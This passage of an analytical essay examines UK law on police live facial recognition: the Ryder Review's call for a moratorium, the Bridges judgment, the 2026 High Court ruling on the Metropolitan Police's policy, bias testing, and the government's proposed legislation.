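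Ryder begins his argument with *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2020), by Fussey and Murray, two academics at the University of Essex. They had observed six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials from start to finish, interviewed people involved and studied internal documents. They argued that common-law powers are too vague for anyone to foresee when the police might use LFR. Ryder reports them as saying that reliance on these powers "is inconsistent" with the UK's human rights obligations, but they wrote more cautiously that it was "likely to be incompatible".

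Fussey and Murray were also writing before the Court of Appeal ruled, so they were criticising the High Court's judgment. The appeal judges later agreed with part of their criticism, but did not hold that the police needed an explicit statutory power. Fussey and Murray wanted an explicit legal basis for clarity, whatever the courts decided, and *Bridges* does not settle that policy argument.

Ryder lists many others who had called for bans or pauses, including Liberty, Big Brother Watch, a European coalition and several American cities. He also mentions that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had limited their facial recognition business. He finds them persuasive and says that the ruling against South Wales Police "fortified" him. The list shows that a suspension was a respectable position, but not that English law required one, and the court had granted only a declaration.

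A Commons committee had opposed general deployment of the technology beyond the existing pilots until its accuracy and bias problems were resolved. The Ryder Review would stop the pilots too, because the deployments in *Bridges* were pilots and still violated rights. That part of the recommendation does follow from the ruling, but a force could give a pilot a proper legal basis by publishing better rules, without waiting for an Act of Parliament.

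The extension to private companies has no basis in the ruling. As Ryder acknowledges, the Human Rights Act does not generally bind them, and Bridges's equality claim rested on a duty of public authorities. Ryder's argument for including them is practical. The Co-op had tried facial recognition in 18 of its shops, and the Metropolitan Police had worked with the owner of the King's Cross development on using it there. If the law restrained only the police, they could get around it by using private companies' tools and databases. That is a good reason to regulate private use but a weaker one to suspend all of it, especially since Ryder had little evidence from private companies.

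The Ada Lovelace Institute, which sponsored Ryder's review, called for a different moratorium in *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022). It would have applied only to public services but covered more technologies than Ryder's, including systems that sort people into categories and any that search for one person among many.

Ryder did not call for a permanent ban, although Gikay (2026) later listed him among those proposing a "blanket prohibition". Ryder thought LFR might be compatible with human rights under a proper legal framework, but was persuaded that this was "not possible" at present.

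### A force that follows the ruling

Suppose a force limits its watchlists to people wanted for violent offences and missing people at risk of serious harm. It allows officers to use LFR only where they have recorded reasonable grounds to expect someone on the list to be there, and it publishes both rules. Its policy requires the software to delete unmatched faces immediately. Before the first deployment, the force pays an independent laboratory to test the software for bias.

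The laboratory needs a large sample. If the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 men and two in 1,000 women, a test on 2,000 of each would produce about two false alerts for men and four for women, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 20,000 of each, the figures would be about 20 and 40, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

If the test finds no worrying difference, the force has a good answer to each of the court's main objections. Its watchlist categories are objective, and its rule on locations is the one the judges gave as an example. It has also verified its supplier's claims, though it would have to keep doing so, because the equality duty is ongoing and the supplier in *Bridges* typically released a new version of its algorithm every year. The force would still need a sound data protection impact assessment, and each deployment would have to be proportionate. But a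 court following *Bridges* would have little reason to call the force's legal framework inadequate.

Ryder would still want a statute. The chief constable could add shoplifters to the watchlist next year by publishing a new policy, and nobody outside the force would have to approve its plans beforehand. The neighbouring force might have looser rules, and a shopping centre beside the police van could run its own system without following either force's rules. These are good reasons for Parliament to legislate, and the judgment does not prevent it from doing so.

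They don't justify making this force switch off its cameras in the meantime, as Recommendation 5 would. In June 2022 Ryder could reasonably have asked which forces, if any, had done all this. That depended on each force's published rules and tests, which he did not examine force by force before concluding that none could use LFR lawfully.

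## What police, courts and government have done since the review

In April 2026 the High Court closely examined the Metropolitan Police (the Met) policy on live facial recognition (LFR) and held that it gave the force an adequate legal basis for using the technology without a new Act. Seven months later the government promised an Act similar to the one Ryder had recommended, but it did not ask the police to stop using LFR in the meantime.

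### Shaun Thompson's claim

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with young people at risk of violence, walked past LFR cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him to his brother, who was wanted on an arrest warrant for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Holgate and Farbey, the judges in the later case, record that the officers doubted they had the right man. The officers still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* reports that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes. In *Bridges*, the police had relied on such checks by officers as a safeguard against error.

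Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. Carlo had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation because the Met had announced it would use LFR there. Two of their barristers, Dan Squires and Aidan Wills, had represented Bridges.

No court ruled on the policy in force when the police stopped Thompson. The Met accepted that parts of it were unclear and might look more permissive than the Met intended. It published a replacement in September 2024 and later paid Thompson a settlement. The judges noted that the Met had decided to review the policy ten weeks before the claim, although Big Brother Watch presents the review as a result of the lawsuit. The replacement came four years after *Bridges*, and the Met had been using LFR operationally since January 2020. That delay supports two barristers' complaint to Ryder that people can sue after a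 breach but the law does little to prevent one.

The claimants then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still left officers too much discretion, mainly over where to put the cameras. They accepted that the police had the power to use LFR and that the policy was accessible. They did not argue that it was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty.

### The Met's answer to the two questions

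The new policy allows LFR in three situations only, and each has its own rules.

| Situation | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | A crime hotspot, a place where missing people are likely to be, or an access route within about 300m of either | At a crime hotspot, five listed groups, including suspects in the main types of offence there and people wanted by the courts; elsewhere, missing people |
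| Security operation | At or near critical infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat | Nine listed groups, including people with terrorism convictions and suspects in offences that threaten public safety |
| Specific intelligence | Where intelligence suggests that an eligible person is likely to be | Six listed groups, including suspects in serious crime, missing people and victims of serious crime |

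The policy has nothing like the catch-all category in South Wales Police's watchlist rules. It also states that the software deletes unmatched templates immediately, which the Court of Appeal had wanted the rules to require. Its rule on specific intelligence is close to the court's example of a proper limit on location.

The argument was therefore about crime hotspots. A hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that police command area. Because the comparison is within each command area, even the part of London with the least crime has hotspots. The listed types of offence include theft, drugs and criminal damage, so a suspected shoplifter can go on the watchlist wherever theft is one of the main local offences.

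Martin Utley, an operational researcher at University College London, estimated for the claimants that hotspots could cover 47% of London, or 85% including their access routes. The Met objected that he had counted back gardens and the Thames. He then measured only roads and paths and got 62%. The Met's figures were 25% for hotspots and 7.6% for the parts of them where it could place cameras.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. An area can qualify by its level of crime or by the rise in crime. Each test could pick out a largely different quarter of London, together covering nearly half the city, which may explain Utley's 47%. The Met's 25% appears to come from a single ranking. Its 7.6% is a share of the whole city, including private buildings. Those figures imply that about 30% of the land inside hotspots is usable. If the same is true of the rest of London, the Met could put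 cameras in about a quarter of the city's usable public space, before counting access routes.

The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They saw no link between the size of the area a policy covers and its lawfulness, since a rule can be clear or arbitrary whatever the size of the area. That is correct on the question the claimants asked, but the percentages would matter more in a challenge to proportionality, which the claimants chose not to bring.

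Squires also argued that the Met could pick almost any crowded place. Lindsey Chiswick, by then the National Police Chiefs' Council's lead on facial recognition, had told Ryder's team that guidance would be enough. She gave a good answer to Squires, which was that crowding did not determine whether a place was a hotspot. The cameras had scanned about 97 faces a minute at a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush and about nine a minute in Thornton Heath, and both were hotspots, while the Tate Modern and Tower Bridge were not.

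### How the High Court read *Bridges*

The Court of Appeal had said that South Wales Police's rules left "too much discretion" to individual officers, and Squires relied on that phrase. Holgate and Farbey read the phrase narrowly. In their view, a broad discretion is lawful if rules govern how officers use it, and the test is whether officers could make arbitrary decisions. They contrasted the policy with an old counter-terrorism power to stop and search people, which the European Court of Human Rights had condemned because an officer could use it on a hunch.

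They also pointed out that Squires had proposed safeguards in *Bridges*, including a reasonable suspicion that the people sought would be present and a watchlist limited to serious criminals. Neither court in that case had treated these as necessary. On this reading, *Bridges* requires clear criteria, but not necessarily strict ones. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) calls the Met's safeguards "materially different" from those that failed in South Wales.

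The judges' reasoning about hotspots is open to question. The policy lets the police identify hotspots from crime data, intelligence "and/or" operational experience. The claimants thought operational experience was too subjective. The judges replied that it meant the force's collective knowledge, applied to a specific test. They also had evidence that the Met works from data, dividing London into a fixed grid of hexagons and scoring each one on three years of crime. But that evidence came from Chiswick's witness statement, and the policy's definition of a hotspot doesn't require the method. The Court of Appeal had faulted South Wales Police for a similar gap between its practice and its rules.

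The other weakness is that people on a watchlist may have no connection with the place where the police use it. Squires complained that someone who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a list used in the north-east. The Met conceded that three of its five groups for crime hotspots had no connection with the location. The judges answered that as long as a watchlist can locate some people, extra names cause "no more or less intrusion" for innocent passers-by. Their own summary of the Met's accuracy tests suggests otherwise. The software wrongly matched about two faces in every 100,000 with 1,000 names on the list, and 17 with 10,000 names. The number of people affected may be small, but it grows with the list, because each extra name is one more person whom a passer-by might happen to resemble, as Thompson did.

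The judges gave some weight to the Met's instructions on proportionality. An authorising officer must refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would work, and must treat LFR as harder to justify the more people it affects. The Court of Appeal had rejected the reasoning behind the second requirement in Bridges, so the Met's policy is stricter than the case law on that point.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, intervened in the case. It accepted that responsible use of LFR could help to prevent crime, but asked the court to reconsider how intrusive the technology had become. The Commission's statistician had counted 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, in which the police scanned about 1.7 million faces. The watchlists averaged 15,537 people, about 17 times the size of the one used on Queen Street in Cardiff. In an average deployment,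 the police scanned about 13,000 faces and identified roughly nine people, or about 0.06% of those on the watchlist.

The court was not persuaded that anything important had changed since *Bridges*. The Met had recently installed permanent cameras in Croydon, but the court declined to consider what these might lead to because that "would involve speculation". The Commission wanted the police to meet a higher standard before using LFR at protests, but the judges said that question was not before them. Carlo's decision to stay away from the Coronation protest was direct evidence of the deterrent effect that nobody had tested in *Bridges*. But under Articles 10 and 11 she argued only that the rules were not clear enough, so the court did not decide whether the deterrence was justified. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the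 challenge left significant questions unanswered.

The case is good evidence that a force can repair its legal framework without Parliament. But it was decided by a lower court than *Bridges*, and Thompson intended to appeal. Big Brother Watch was still raising money for the appeal on 30 April, when it published *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026).

### Testing for bias

In 2023 the Met commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test its software. The laboratory ran footage from real deployments through the system afterwards and calculated the error rates for lists of 1,000 and 10,000 names at a similarity threshold of 0.6. Chiswick told the High Court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by gender or race in how often the software recognised people on the list or flagged people who were not on it. The claimants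 did not dispute this, and nobody referred the judges to the report itself.

This is much closer to what the Court of Appeal wanted than anything South Wales Police had offered. The laboratory was independent of the supplier, and it tested the finished software. But the judgment does not give the laboratory's sample size. At one false match in 6,000, a sample of 60,000 faces would produce only about ten false matches, too few for a useful comparison between ethnic groups.

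The Met also raised its face-match threshold to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024. This should reduce false alerts, but the remaining ones may still fall unevenly across demographic groups.

Results on the street have been far better than in South Wales, where 72% of alerts were false:

- From January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of the Met's alerts were false, or one for every 33,435 faces.
- In the rest of 2024 there were 453 alerts, none of them false.
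- From January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and in four of those cases officers did not approach the person.

Big Brother Watch says the Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. If the scans were spread evenly over the year, there was about one false alert for every 270,000 faces. That rate is low, but 12 false alerts are too few to show whether the software is fair to everyone.

The claimants brought no equality claim, so the judges did not decide whether this testing satisfies the duty. It probably does most of what the duty requires for the Met's own software at the settings tested. A force with different software or a lower threshold would need its own evidence.

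Thompson feared that the Met often sends its cameras to places with larger Black communities. If so, the police would scan and stop more Black people even if the software made no mistakes, and the equality duty requires a force to consider that too. The Met's policy calls for an equality assessment with each application to use LFR. In court, Squires only "faintly asserted" the risk of discrimination, and the judges did not pursue it.

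### The promised Act

In 2022 a minister told MPs that the law on facial recognition was already comprehensive. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November under a different government, calls it "a vast patchwork system". Ministers consulted on a new framework between December 2025 and February 2026, so they were already planning legislation before the Met won its case, and they kept the plan after it won.

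The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the formal response to the consultation, proposes much of what Ryder wanted.

| | Ryder's review | Government plan |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | An Act with binding codes | An Act with a statutory code that all forces must follow |
| Technologies | All biometrics | Biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies" |
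| Private companies | Under the Act, and under the code for LFR | A separate legal code |
| Testing | Accuracy and equality assessments before use | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race |
| Enforcement | A breach of the code could be a ground for judicial review | A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force |
| LFR until then | Suspended | Continues, with more vans |

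The watchdog would have enforcement powers, which the present commissioner lacks. The government does not say that a force would need the watchdog's approval before adopting a new technology, which was one of Ryder's main proposals for preventing breaches. The framework would also cover "other public bodies", but its scope may be narrower than that phrase suggests, because EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes their part in it as limited safeguarding uses.

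The proposed rule on location could be weak. According to the Home Office, the police would use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". With 15,000 names on a watchlist, that is true of almost any busy street in London. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal gave the example of having reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *would* be there. The government was summarising its plans for the press, and the Act may be more exact, but the rule as described would restrict the Met less than the Met's own policy does.

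William Webster, the current commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. At recent deployments, he had seen differences in practice between forces. Ryder predicted this inconsistency, and the Met's victory does not resolve it. Digital rights groups had already sent the Home Office a list of "minimum, necessary" protections in June, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

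This does not mean that *Bridges* required a statute. The government's reasons for legislating are public confidence, consistency between forces and "supporting adoption" of new surveillance technology. The Act would give the police specific powers as well as obligations, so it could extend their use of biometrics, as the 2001 law on DNA did.

### Using LFR in the meantime

Ministers and police chiefs justify continuing to use facial recognition mainly by pointing to arrests. The Home Office credits the fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also says crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are solid evidence that the system finds wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas without cameras.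 At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The system had correctly identified the other 79, and the police let them go.

The government has put £11 million into tripling the number of LFR vans available to forces in England and Wales. The Met announced its own expansion in June 2026, two months after the judgment. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" (quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026).

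As Ryder recommended, the Scottish government intends to make sure that police use of facial recognition is lawful before any deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

In England and Wales, the use of LFR has meanwhile spread beyond crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that Home Office documents from October 2026 describe LFR for administrative immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag people who have done nothing wrong. Neither a laboratory test nor an officer comparing the two photographs would catch such an error, because the software could have matched the face correctly.
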